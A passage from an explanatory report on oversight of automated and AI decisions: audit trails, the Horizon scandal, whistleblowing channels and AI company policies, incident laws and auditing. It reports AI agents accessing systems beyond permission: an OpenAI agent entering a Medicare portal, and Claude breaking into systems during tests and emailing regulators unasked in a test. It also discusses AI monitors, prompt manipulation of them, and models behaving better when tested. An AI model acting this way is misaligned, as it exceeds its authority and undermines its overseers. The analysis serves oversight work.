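The office can look for missing records by comparing its trail with one that someone else keeps. If the payment system shows 1,500 holds in a year and the trail contains 1,487 approvals, 13 holds need an explanation. Partly for this reason, Kuehlewind and Birkholz want users, agents and outside services to keep separate records. They acknowledge that their design fails if a service refuses to record what happened or if the operators of all the systems collude.

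An entry can also be false from the start. A log could have attributed Mythos Preview's simulated keypress to a person, and a hash chain would have preserved that false entry. A valid signature shows only that someone or something used the signing key, and caseworkers may share passwords when the office is busy. A model's written reasoning may not show what drove its action, so an accurate copy of that reasoning doesn't prove why the model acted.

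No log can prove that a signatory read anything. Timing data can show that they probably did not, as with Cigna's batch denials, but 39 minutes with a file open could mean careful study or an unrelated phone call. Recording activity such as scrolling narrows the possibilities, though a caseworker can scroll without reading.

Written reasons are better evidence that a caseworker read the documents if they mention a detail that is in the documents but not in the software's summary. They are less useful if the software drafts them. The office could ask caseworkers to write their reasons before seeing any summary, and an auditor could check a sample of the reasons against the documents.

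### The Post Office Horizon case

The British Post Office relied on computer records that were wrong, and people went to prison as a result. From 1999 it introduced Horizon, a Fujitsu accounting system, in its branches. Many were run by *subpostmasters*, self-employed people whom the Post Office held liable for shortfalls. Between 1999 and 2015, prosecutors brought cases against more than 900 of them for offences such as theft and false accounting, and the Post Office itself brought about 700 of these cases. Much of the evidence consisted of shortfalls that Horizon showed.

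In December 2019 the High Court ruled in *Bates v Post Office* that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust" and that software faults had caused discrepancies in branch accounts. The court also found that Fujitsu staff could insert, change or delete branch data remotely without the subpostmaster knowing. The Post Office had denied for years that this was possible. Some transactions that Fujitsu inserted looked as if the subpostmaster had made them.

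A subpostmaster who denied making an entry was contradicting a record that appeared to identify them. English courts made such records harder to challenge by presuming that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not. Until 2000, a party relying on a computer record in a criminal trial had to show that the computer had worked properly, but Parliament abolished that rule.

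Subpostmasters had little chance of producing evidence against Horizon. Fujitsu held the detailed audit data, and in many cases the Post Office did not obtain it before prosecuting. Fujitsu also kept a list of known errors, which the Post Office at first resisted disclosing in the *Bates* case. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more in 2024.

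A hash chain alone would not have prevented these convictions. Fujitsu's witnesses had told courts that digital seals protected the audit files, but a seal can only show that nobody changed a file after it was sealed. If a software fault produces a false shortfall, or a technician inserts a transaction before sealing, the seal preserves the wrong figure and can make it look more trustworthy.

The housing office should therefore record what the software company's technicians do as carefully as what its caseworkers do. Technicians should use accounts in their own names, never a caseworker's. Each remote session should have an approval, an end time and a list of changes. The office should tell anyone whose claim a technician altered.

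A tenant accused of fraud should receive the full record of their claim, along with any known software faults that could have affected it. Disclosure might help some dishonest claimants invent an excuse. But the office can check an excuse against the bank statements, whereas an honest tenant cannot discover a software fault without the office's help.

### Privacy and surveillance of staff

The sample record includes a tenant's salary and a nearly minute-by-minute account of a caseworker's morning. A blackmailer could exploit thousands of such records, and a manager might be tempted to use them to rank staff by speed.

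The risk to tenants' privacy is easier to reduce. The office can store the documents in a restricted database and put only their fingerprints in the audit trail. An auditor with permission to open a document can then verify that it is the original, while someone who has only the trail cannot read it. Sharif forbids raw inputs and outputs in the trail. That makes the separate database essential, because a fingerprint cannot show what the caseworker saw if the document is lost.

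A fingerprint can reveal an item that has few possible values. There are only 101 whole-number scores from 0 to 100, so anyone could calculate the fingerprint of each one and see which matches. To prevent this, the office can add a long random number to each item before calculating the fingerprint and keep that number with the restricted documents. Once the office destroys both the item and the number, nobody can test guesses against the fingerprint, and the chain remains intact.

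Deletion is harder if the personal data is in the chain itself. Sharif's format replaces the deleted record with a "tombstone" that contains the original's fingerprint, so the next record still matches. But a forger could then rewrite everything before the tombstone and change the tombstone to match, because no later record contains a fingerprint of the tombstone itself. The format also produces a fingerprint for the whole session, which would expose this forgery if an outsider holds a copy.

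A tombstone also cannot show that the deletion was justified. A manager could remove an embarrassing record and cite data protection, so someone outside the team should approve each deletion. The GDPR's right to erasure has exceptions for legal obligations and legal claims, so the office can usually keep a record for as long as the tenant could still challenge the decision.

Kuehlewind and Birkholz warn that a shared identifier used to follow one task across several organisations can also let others track a person's activity from one service to the next. They suggest encrypting the identifier so that only chosen auditors can read it, or using a different one for each service. In the earlier example, the bank could see a code in place of the caseworker's name, while the housing office kept the key.

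Data that can expose rubber-stamping can also make work miserable for staff. In *Bărbulescu v Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights set out factors for judging whether an employer's monitoring of communications is lawful. They include whether the employee was notified, how far the monitoring went, whether the employer had legitimate reasons, and whether a less intrusive method would have worked. The case concerned private messages sent at work, but the factors are a sensible guide for an audit trail.

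By that standard, the office has a good reason to record which documents a caseworker opened, since a tenant's case may depend on it. Webcam images and keystrokes would add little, because they also cannot prove that the caseworker was reading. Total activity time has some value because it can reveal a four-second approval, but the difference between 20 and 30 minutes is less informative, since it may only reflect how complicated the claims were.

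The office could limit managers to team figures but let the city's auditor examine individual caseworkers' records. It should also log every search of the trail and let the caseworkers' union read the log, so that a manager who looks up one person's timings has to explain why.

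## How reporting channels bring problems to people who can act

Suppose a caseworker in the housing office searches the audit trail and finds that the fraud software mostly flags claimants who recently changed banks. The caseworker needs a reporting channel that reaches someone with the power to stop the software. An email address that nobody has to read is not enough, and neither is a manager who can only promise to pass the message on.

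### Four kinds of channel

Channels differ in who reports and who receives the report:

- **Internal reports** go from staff to someone inside the organisation. That person can often fix the problem fastest, but may also have reasons to hide it.
- **Disclosures to a regulator** go from staff to an outside authority. It can force the organisation to act, but may know little about the system, and the person who reports may be risking their job.
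- **Mandatory incident reports** go from the organisation to an authority. The law sets the trigger and the deadline, but the organisation has to notice the incident and classify it honestly.
- **Complaints** come from the people affected. A tenant knows things about their own case that no caseworker does, but rarely knows whether the same thing has happened to others.

These channels need to connect. If the complaints desk corrects 30 wrongly withheld payments one at a time, the software will keep making the same mistake. The office could decide that three successful complaints with the same cause count as a report about the system, which someone must then investigate.

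### One report from submission to closure

The caseworker has counted 41 recent bank changes among the last 60 proposals. In a well-designed channel, the report might go like this:

1. **Day 1, submission.** The caseworker fills in an outside company's online form without giving a name, lists the relevant record numbers and receives a password for an anonymous mailbox. If the form required a name, a caseworker on a temporary contract might keep quiet.
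2. **Day 1, choice of recipient.** Questions about the software normally go to the head of the fraud team, whose team benefits from the savings. The caseworker picks the head of tenant services instead. A recipient whom the report criticises could close it, or try to find out who wrote it.
3. **Day 3, acknowledgement.** The head of tenant services confirms receipt and promises an answer by day 30. Without a deadline, a busy manager can leave a report unread for months without ever deciding to ignore it.
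4. **Day 10, investigation.** A search of the audit trail shows a recent bank change in 68% of proposals but only 9% of all claims. The head of tenant services suspends the system.
5. **Day 28, answer.** The caseworker learns through the mailbox what the office found and did. If they heard nothing, they might conclude that reporting is pointless and tell their colleagues so.
6. **Day 30, closure.** The office records the finding, the reasons and the action. Without that record, the next person to notice the pattern would have to start again, and an auditor could not tell a rejected report from a lost one.

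If the head of tenant services had found nothing wrong, the caseworker should still have received reasons and a way to appeal to someone else.

Anonymous reports are harder to investigate because the investigator cannot question the reporter in person. The mailbox reduces this problem but does not remove it. In a team of four, the details of a report may also reveal who wrote it. A confidential channel, in which only one person knows the reporter's name, makes follow-up easier but requires staff to trust that person.

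### How aviation made it safer to admit mistakes

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its way to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. They told United, which warned its own pilots, but there was no established way for the warning to reach TWA.

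The FAA started a national safety reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could punish them, so NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences, began receiving the reports the following year. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System has since received more than two million reports.

Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report. NASA's analysts read each report and may phone the reporter with questions. They then return the part of the form with the reporter's name and add an anonymised version to a public database. If the hazard is urgent, they alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it.

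The FAA also gives pilots a reason to report violations. It will not fine them or suspend their licences for an accidental violation if they reported it within ten days and had a clean record for the previous five years. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

NASA cannot order anyone to act on an alert. Because reporting is voluntary, the database cannot show how often a hazard occurs, and reports may rise just because more people are filing them. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but so many other things have changed that nobody can say how much of the improvement came from these reports.

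Two features would still suit AI: the body that receives reports is separate from the one that punishes, and lessons from one organisation reach the others. If three cities use the same fraud software and a warning about it stays in one city's housing office, tenants in the other two remain exposed to the same problem.

### What the figures on hotlines show

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' 2024 report covers 1,921 cases of fraud committed by organisations' own staff and managers. Tips uncovered 43% of them, internal audits 14% and external audits 3%. Just over half the tips came from employees, and many of the rest came from customers and suppliers, which is a reason to open a channel to outsiders. Organisations with a hotline typically lost about half as much per fraud as those without one.

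These figures cover only discovered frauds. If audits find some well-hidden kinds of fraud better than tips do, but organisations rarely audit for them, the figures will understate what audits could do. Organisations with hotlines also tend to have other safeguards, which could explain part of the difference in losses.

Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch's 2020 paper on company hotlines analyses nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 American public companies. Companies with more internal reports had fewer and smaller government fines and material lawsuits, according to a summary in *AI Companies* by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports people who report problems at AI companies. In an earlier version of the analysis, a company whose staff used the reporting system one standard deviation more than average had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and paid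 20.4% less in settlements over three years.

One explanation is that reports let managers fix problems before they end up in court. Another is that well-run companies break fewer laws and also have staff who are willing to speak up. If so, a new hotline at a badly run company might achieve little. The comparison could also understate the benefit of reporting, because companies with more misconduct should have more to report. A study of companies required by a new law to introduce a channel would be better evidence, since those companies did not choose it.

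Fraud also differs from most AI safety problems because the company is usually the victim and wants to catch the culprit. A report that a model is unsafe may instead delay a launch the whole company is looking forward to. The evidence from fraud therefore shows that insiders notice a great deal, but it does not show that an AI company would welcome their reports.

A low number of reports is not reassuring, because a housing office that receives none in a year may have excellent software or staff who are afraid to report problems.

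### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic has a separate policy for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it updated in February 2026. Staff can use an anonymous hotline run by another company and choose who receives the report. The choice matters because the Responsible Scaling Officer helps decide on releases and should not judge complaints about those decisions. The board receives an update every quarter, so a manager cannot easily keep reports from the directors.

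Employees can also raise a worry informally, without triggering an investigation. This makes it easier to ask a half-formed question, but someone can leave the conversation believing they have reported a problem when nobody has a duty to look into it. The person they talk to should tell them that the conversation is not a formal report and offer to turn it into one.

According to AIWI, which assessed an earlier version, the policy covers only suspected breaches of the scaling policy, and Anthropic handles other misconduct under rules it had not published. An employee who thinks a model treats disabled users unfairly would therefore have to report it another way. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* also list an emergency alert system for staff to report harmful uses of its services and a general forum for them to make safety suggestions. Users can email the company about safety problems.

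### OpenAI's policy

OpenAI introduced an anonymous reporting line in April 2024. The next month, the company faced criticism for requiring departing employees to sign a promise not to disparage it or risk losing their vested shares. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, recount that Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, putting nearly $2 million at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

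OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) treats misconduct and AI safety concerns differently. For misconduct, the company aims to acknowledge a report within two business days, checks for conflicts of interest before assigning it, and gives an update within 30 days, barring extenuating circumstances. In some cases, such as harassment, it may contact the reporter 30 to 45 days after closing the case to ask whether anyone has retaliated.

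A safety concern gets a review, which the policy distinguishes from a formal investigation. The compliance team and subject experts ask whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They can take the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee. The reporter learns when the review has ended, but the policy sets no deadline for it.

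A reasonable argument for treating safety concerns differently from misconduct is that researchers often disagree in good faith about whether a model is safe, and treating every disagreement as an accusation would discourage debate. But someone outside a team cannot always tell whether it deliberately skipped a required test, which is misconduct, or ran the test so badly that it revealed nothing, which may count only as a safety concern. If it counts only as a safety concern, the reporter loses the 30-day update. OpenAI could solve this by applying the misconduct deadlines to both kinds of report.

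Under OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, staff may go to an outside authority without telling the company first. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls it the most comprehensive policy from a frontier AI company, but finds no appeal process and no published measure of whether the system works.

### How the companies compare

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) scored nine companies' whistleblowing policies from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria drawn mainly from international standards. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0, while DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral averaged between 0 and 0.5. Companies scored zero on criteria for which the assessors found no information, so a zero can mean that a company hasn't disclosed a safeguard or that it doesn't have one.

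The differences among the top three are too small to mean much. OpenAI got no points for anonymous two-way reporting, although its policy promises it. Full marks on that item would raise its average to about 5.6. The Future of Life Institute also gave OpenAI full marks for having a separate channel for reports about senior executives, but AIWI found no such process in the policy. Google's score is based largely on its answers to a survey, because it has not published a full policy.

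None of the nine companies in the comparison got any points for tracking whether its channel works, keeping a secure record of cases, or monitoring for retaliation for at least a year afterwards. Anthropic also scored zero for confirming receipt within seven days and for giving feedback within three months.

People may not use even a good reporting policy. In AIWI's survey of AI company insiders, one person wrote that they did not know the reporting procedures well and felt uncomfortable asking. Another expected subtle consequences rather than dismissal. These individual comments do not show how common such fears are. The Information reports that when AIWI asked AI companies to publish their policies, one unnamed company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter.

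AIWI advises insiders to see a lawyer before reporting a serious matter internally. It cites research finding that over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws involved people who had reported internally. But most people report internally first, including three-quarters of those who received whistleblower awards from the US financial regulator in 2021, so internal reporters would make up most retaliation cases even if reporting externally were just as risky.

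### What the law requires

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel for employees whose jobs involve assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The developer must update the reporter every month and share reports and responses with its officers and directors every quarter, but a report accusing an officer or director of wrongdoing does not go to that person. An engineer with other duties who notices a problem may not be able to use the channel. LawAI points out that an older California law already protects employees who report violations of the law, whatever their job.

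SB 53 also protects these employees if they report a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Sayidali and colleagues object that the threshold for catastrophic risk is too high, since it requires more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. An employee who warned of a smaller disaster that broke no law might not be protected.

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive generally requires organisations with at least 50 workers to have an internal reporting channel. Since August 2026 it has also protected people from retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act. The EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened its own encrypted reporting tool in November 2025. People with a professional connection to a developer can stay anonymous while they report in any EU language and answer follow-up questions. The tool suits a researcher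 at a frontier developer, while a caseworker with doubts about fraud software would usually go to a national authority.

The main deadlines are these:

| Rule | Who must tell whom | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, incidents | Frontier developer tells California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident | January 2026 |
| SB 53, imminent danger | Frontier developer tells an appropriate authority | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
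| SB 53, internal channel | Large frontier developer tells the reporter | Monthly updates | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developer tells the state | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | January 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Developer of a high-risk system tells the national authority | 15 days after becoming aware of a serious incident; 10 days for a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | December 2027 for stand-alone systems |
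| EU whistleblower directive | Organisation tells the reporter | 7 days to acknowledge; 3 months to give feedback | August 2026 for breaches of the AI Act |

If a reporting deadline starts when an organisation discovers a problem, the organisation has some reason to avoid looking closely for problems. Article 73 partly addresses this by also requiring the developer to report as soon as it establishes a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the incident. The developer can send an incomplete first report and add details later, which makes a short deadline more realistic.

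The United States has no federal whistleblower law written for AI companies. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and it went to a Senate committee (U.S. Congress, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, this time covering contractors too. Neither had become law by August, when Sayidali and two colleagues, including Koch, who leads AIWI, urged Congress to strengthen them.

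It is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who foresaw OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and warned the government. Congress could also weaken existing rules. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported on a draft bill that would override state AI laws. If the override covered SB 53's reporting rules, employees would need equally strong federal rules to replace them.

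### The Medicare portal breach

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into a restricted statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (Health Tech World, 2026) reports that the agent was working on a health research task and opened both public and non-public files. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, 84 days later. *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives these dates and reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records.

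Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public about two weeks after OpenAI's notice. He complained to Sam Altman directly and said that disclosure had taken "way too long", as Kobie (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*. Three other government systems may also have been compromised, according to Hollingworth (2026) in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*.

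The delay mattered even if the agent took nothing sensitive. For twelve weeks, Services Australia could not close the gap the agent had used or check whether anyone else had found it. An agency that deletes its access logs after 60 days would have already deleted those from 18 June by the time it heard about the incident.

If OpenAI had noticed the breach the day it happened, a 72-hour rule would have required a report by 21 June, and a 15-day rule by 3 July. But the laws in the table would probably not have helped Services Australia. Most incidents covered by SB 53 involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and this one apparently involved none of these. A report under SB 53 would also have gone to California, which has no clear duty to warn an agency in Canberra. Incident laws should therefore require developers to tell the owner of any system their agent has entered, as well as the regulator.

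Services Australia had already had trouble getting information from companies. In December 2025, iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* reported that the agency could not compel others to share details of breaches involving credentials it had issued. The federal auditor recommended new powers. The article concerned companies that hold Medicare numbers, not AI agents, but in both cases the agency depends on someone else choosing to tell it.

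A developer needs some time to find out what its agent did, and many mistaken warnings would waste agencies' time. A short first notice would address most of these concerns. It would give the time of access, the system involved, what the agent appears to have opened, and whom to contact. The full analysis could follow weeks later.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays within the Australian government as well as at OpenAI. A deadline for the sender cannot fix the government's delays, so an agency should also decide in advance who reads such a notice, who covers for them at weekends, and how soon they must alert the people who can lock the system.

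### When the reporter is an AI system

AI systems now read more of an organisation's records than any employee could, so they may be the first to notice wrongdoing. In May 2025 Anthropic described a test in which Claude Opus 4 found signs of falsified clinical trial data. The model had access to email and had been told to act boldly on its values. It emailed American regulators and copied in a news organisation without asking anyone first. The fraud was invented for the test, and the model could not interview witnesses or visit the clinic.

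Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude, which sets out how the model should behave, tells it to practically rule out reporting problems to outsiders without authorisation, at least for now. Anthropic's reasons are that the model's judgement is not yet good enough, that mistakes could do serious harm, and that society has no arrangements for such reports. Claude may still object, refuse to help, or use a channel that someone with the authority has opened to it. OpenAI's policy for staff counts "agents" as personnel, but presumably in the legal sense of people who act for the company, so it gives AI agents no channel of their own.

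The rule against outside reports leaves a model with no useful way to report wrongdoing by the people in charge of it. An authorised channel to someone independent, such as a board committee, would reduce this problem without letting the model decide whom to contact in the outside world.

Some developers also want AI systems to look for problems. Under its scaling policy, Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to analyse them for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, both people and AI systems. Such a system will produce false alarms, which can easily outnumber real problems when those are rare.

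Suppose an AI monitor reads the housing office's 12,000 approvals a year, of which 20 involve serious wrongdoing, such as a caseworker stopping a neighbour's payments out of spite. If the monitor catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will send 18 correct reports and about 120 false ones, so only 13% of its reports will be correct. If it wrongly flags 0.1% instead, it will send about 12 false reports, and 60% of its reports will be correct.

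The office could investigate 138 reports a year, but it should not treat any of them as proof. These rules would help:

- **Evidence:** The monitor must cite the records behind each report. A person then checks those records instead of relying on the monitor's summary.
- **Limited powers:** The monitor may flag a case or briefly hold an action that the office can easily resume. It may not discipline anyone, lock their account or contact outsiders.
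- **Fairness to the accused:** Nobody outside the investigation learns the caseworker's name until a person has verified the report, and the caseworker can respond before any decision.
- **Protection from manipulation:** Someone could hide text in a document to make the monitor accuse a colleague. The investigator therefore looks for independent evidence, such as the payment system's own records.
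- **Independence:** The team that the monitor watches cannot switch it off, retrain it or delete its reports without approval from someone outside the team.

Good whistleblowing policies protect people who report in good faith but turn out to be wrong, because otherwise only those who are certain would speak. Similarly, a developer that penalised a model during training for every report an investigator could not confirm might teach it to keep quiet, while rewarding every report would teach it to accuse too readily. The developer could instead judge each report on the evidence the model had at the time, and use invented cases with known answers to test how much wrongdoing it misses and how often it accuses innocent people.

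## How auditors test whether oversight works

Even with two signatures on the approval form, a complete audit trail and a good reporting channel, the housing office's director might not know whether caseworkers read the claims they approve. The council and the tenants know even less and have good reason not to rely on the director's word, so they need someone independent to check.

### The parts of an assurance engagement

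Accountants call the result of such a check *assurance*: an independent practitioner's stated conclusion, based on evidence, about whether a claim meets set criteria. ISAE 3000 is the international standard for assurance on matters other than past financial results. In the housing office, its main elements would be:

- **Claim:** The director states that caseworkers properly reviewed every proposal last year.
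- **Practitioner:** The city's auditor tests that statement.
- **Users:** The council and the tenants rely on the auditor's conclusion.
- **Criteria:** "Properly" means that the caseworker opened every document, recorded an opinion before seeing the score, and gave a reason that matches the file.
- **Evidence:** The auditor uses interviews, the audit trail and a fresh look at some of the claims.

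Under ISAE 3000, criteria must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and a practitioner who lacks suitable criteria should not accept the work. The housing office's criteria are easy to understand but incomplete, because a caseworker could meet all of them and still make an absurd decision. The auditor should therefore ask for another criterion, for example that a competent colleague could reasonably have reached the same decision.

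The standard allows two levels of assurance. For *reasonable assurance*, the auditor collects enough evidence to make a wrong conclusion unlikely, then states a positive opinion that caseworkers met the criteria in all material respects. For *limited assurance*, the auditor does less work and states only that nothing came to their attention to suggest that caseworkers fell short. Readers can easily mistake the second statement for the first. An auditor who checks less is more likely to miss failures, so a council that wants to know whether caseworkers read the files should pay for reasonable assurance.

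### On paper and in practice

A safeguard can be well designed and still fail in use, so auditors distinguish its design from its *operating effectiveness*, which is whether it worked in practice over a period. SOC 2 reports, which American accountants developed for companies that handle other organisations' data, come in two types. A Type 1 report covers whether safeguards were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months, and lists the auditor's tests and any failures.

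Suppose the housing office's payment system accepts a hold only from a caseworker's account. A Type 1 report in January would confirm this. If the office ran short of staff in July and let the software use a caseworker's login, only a Type 2 report could reveal that.

Many companies also advertise certification under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI. The certifier checks that the organisation has a policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks, audits itself and corrects problems. The certificate covers the parts of the organisation named in its scope and normally lasts three years, with yearly visits.

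| Document | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 1 | Safeguards were suitably designed on one date | Whether staff followed them |
| SOC 2 Type 2 | Safeguards met the chosen criteria over a period | Whether the reviewers' decisions were right |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The organisation manages AI in the way the standard requires | Whether a particular system is safe, or its reviewers catch faults |

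An organisation could hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate even if its caseworkers missed most faults, as long as it had assessed that risk and had a process for dealing with it. Buyers who treat the certificate as a safety rating therefore overestimate what it shows.

### Four ways to test a sign-off

Auditors usually combine four kinds of test.

**Inquiry** means asking people. The auditor could ask each caseworker, without a manager in the room, when they last refused a proposal and what happened next. The answers can reveal problems that wouldn't appear in any record, such as a supervisor who sighs at every refusal. But people tend to describe what they are supposed to do, so under auditing standards, inquiry alone is not enough to prove that a safeguard worked.

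**Observation** involves sitting beside a caseworker for a morning to see how often the phone rings and whether the screen hides important documents. People read more carefully when someone is watching, so the auditor can compare that morning's timings with those in the audit trail for the week before.

**Inspection** means examining records. The auditor samples approvals and checks who approved each one, which documents they opened and whether their reasons match the file.

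In **reperformance**, the auditor or an experienced caseworker from another city decides a sample of claims again from the original documents, without seeing the score or the first decision. This is the most informative of these tests, but it takes the most time. At half an hour per claim, 60 claims take 30 hours. The new reviewer will sometimes disagree with the original one about a difficult claim, so the auditor must decide beforehand what counts as a fault and who settles disputes.

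The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of American public companies, warned in a 2013 practice alert that verifying a sign-off provides little or no evidence by itself that the review was effective. A signature looks the same whether the reviewer spent 40 minutes reading or, as at Cigna, about a second. The auditor also needs to know what the reviewer looked for, what would have made them refuse, and how they dealt with anything odd. A caseworker's approvals mean little if the caseworker cannot describe a proposal they would refuse.

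### What 60 clean approvals prove

Suppose caseworkers approve 12,000 proposals in a year, and the auditor reperforms 60 chosen at random and finds no fault. If the true share of faulty approvals is *p*, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains none is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The auditor looks for the fault rate at which a clean sample would be a one-in-twenty fluke. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 gives:

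*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For a sample of 60, *p* is about 4.9%. The auditor can be 95% confident that the rate of faulty approvals is no higher than that, but up to about 580 of the year's approvals could still be faulty.

| Sample with no faults | Highest fault rate at 95% confidence | Approvals out of 12,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | 1,360 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 580 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 120 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 36 |

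A single fault in the sample of 60 raises the limit to about 7.7%, or 920 approvals. The acceptable error rate depends on the harm errors could cause. A rate of 4.9% might be tolerable for bank statement requests, but not for decisions that could lead to people losing their homes.

The calculation assumes the auditor recognises every fault. If the auditor spots only three in four, the fault rate could be as high as about 6.5%, or 780 approvals, even if a sample of 60 appears clean.

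A clean sample is also better evidence that the approvals were correct than that caseworkers checked them. If 1% of the software's proposals are faulty and caseworkers approve every proposal unread, a random sample of 60 would still be clean 55% of the time. To test the caseworkers, the auditor needs to plant errors among the proposals, and should write them personally because the office might choose faults that are easy to catch.

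Finally, a sample can represent only the list it came from. Anthropic ran into this problem when it searched for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during security tests. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff assembling material for the evaluation group METR then found a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

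An auditor could not have found the fourth incident by sampling the original 141,000, however carefully. Auditors should therefore check that a list is complete before sampling from it, for instance by comparing the housing office's approvals with the payment system's record of holds. Preparing for an audit can also be useful in itself, since Anthropic's staff found the missing transcripts before METR had reviewed them.

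### New York's audits of hiring tools

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. It requires employers who use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to get a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the tool.

The auditor mainly calculates *impact ratios*. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool. The audit does not test whether recruiters notice when the tool is wrong.

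Using a human reviewer can put an employer outside the law's scope. The city's rules cover a tool if its output is the only factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor, or is used to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement. An employer can therefore decide that it needs no audit because its recruiters treat the score as one consideration among many, and outsiders cannot easily check whether they do.

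In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers did not conclude that the other employers broke the law, because some may not use automated hiring tools and others may have decided that the law does not cover theirs. They used "null compliance" for cases where an outsider cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law.

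In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had received only two complaints about these tools. When the auditors made test calls to the city's information line, 75% never reached the agency. The agency had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

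Complaints are a poor way to enforce this law, because rejected candidates may not know that software scored them. If employers had to list every scoring tool they used in a public register and explain why any unaudited tool needed no audit, the city could investigate those explanations.

### The EU's audits of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to pay for an independent audit every year. The platform must give the auditor access to relevant data and premises. The auditor must reach reasonable assurance on each obligation and give an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". A platform that receives recommendations has a month to explain what it will do about them.

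The law limits the auditor's conflicts of interest, though the platform still chooses the firm. A firm may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, accept a fee that depends on the result, or sell the platform other services related to the audited matters in the year before or after the audit.

Platforms may remove confidential information from the published report, but they must send the complete version to the European Commission and the national regulator and explain the removals. Both regulators can therefore check whether a platform has hidden something important.

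These auditors have a harder job than those in New York because they must judge whether a platform has taken reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against broad risks, such as harm to elections or to children. Two competent auditors could disagree about what is "effective" because there is no standard test. They can be more precise about narrower duties, such as whether the platform gives users reasons when it removes their posts.

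### METR's reviews of Anthropic

No comparable law requires frontier AI companies to hire auditors, so outside review of their risk reports depends largely on voluntary agreements. METR, a non-profit, reviewed several of Anthropic's reports in 2026. It broadly agreed with the company about the level of risk, but often thought the reasoning in the reports was weak.

In March, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, though not negligible. But it doubted that Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough. The model might have behaved better because it could tell it was being tested, and METR knew of some minor misbehaviour the tests had missed. METR was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

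METR was more critical of Anthropic's February argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey of Anthropic's staff, and METR found the sample too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including METR's own tests of the model.

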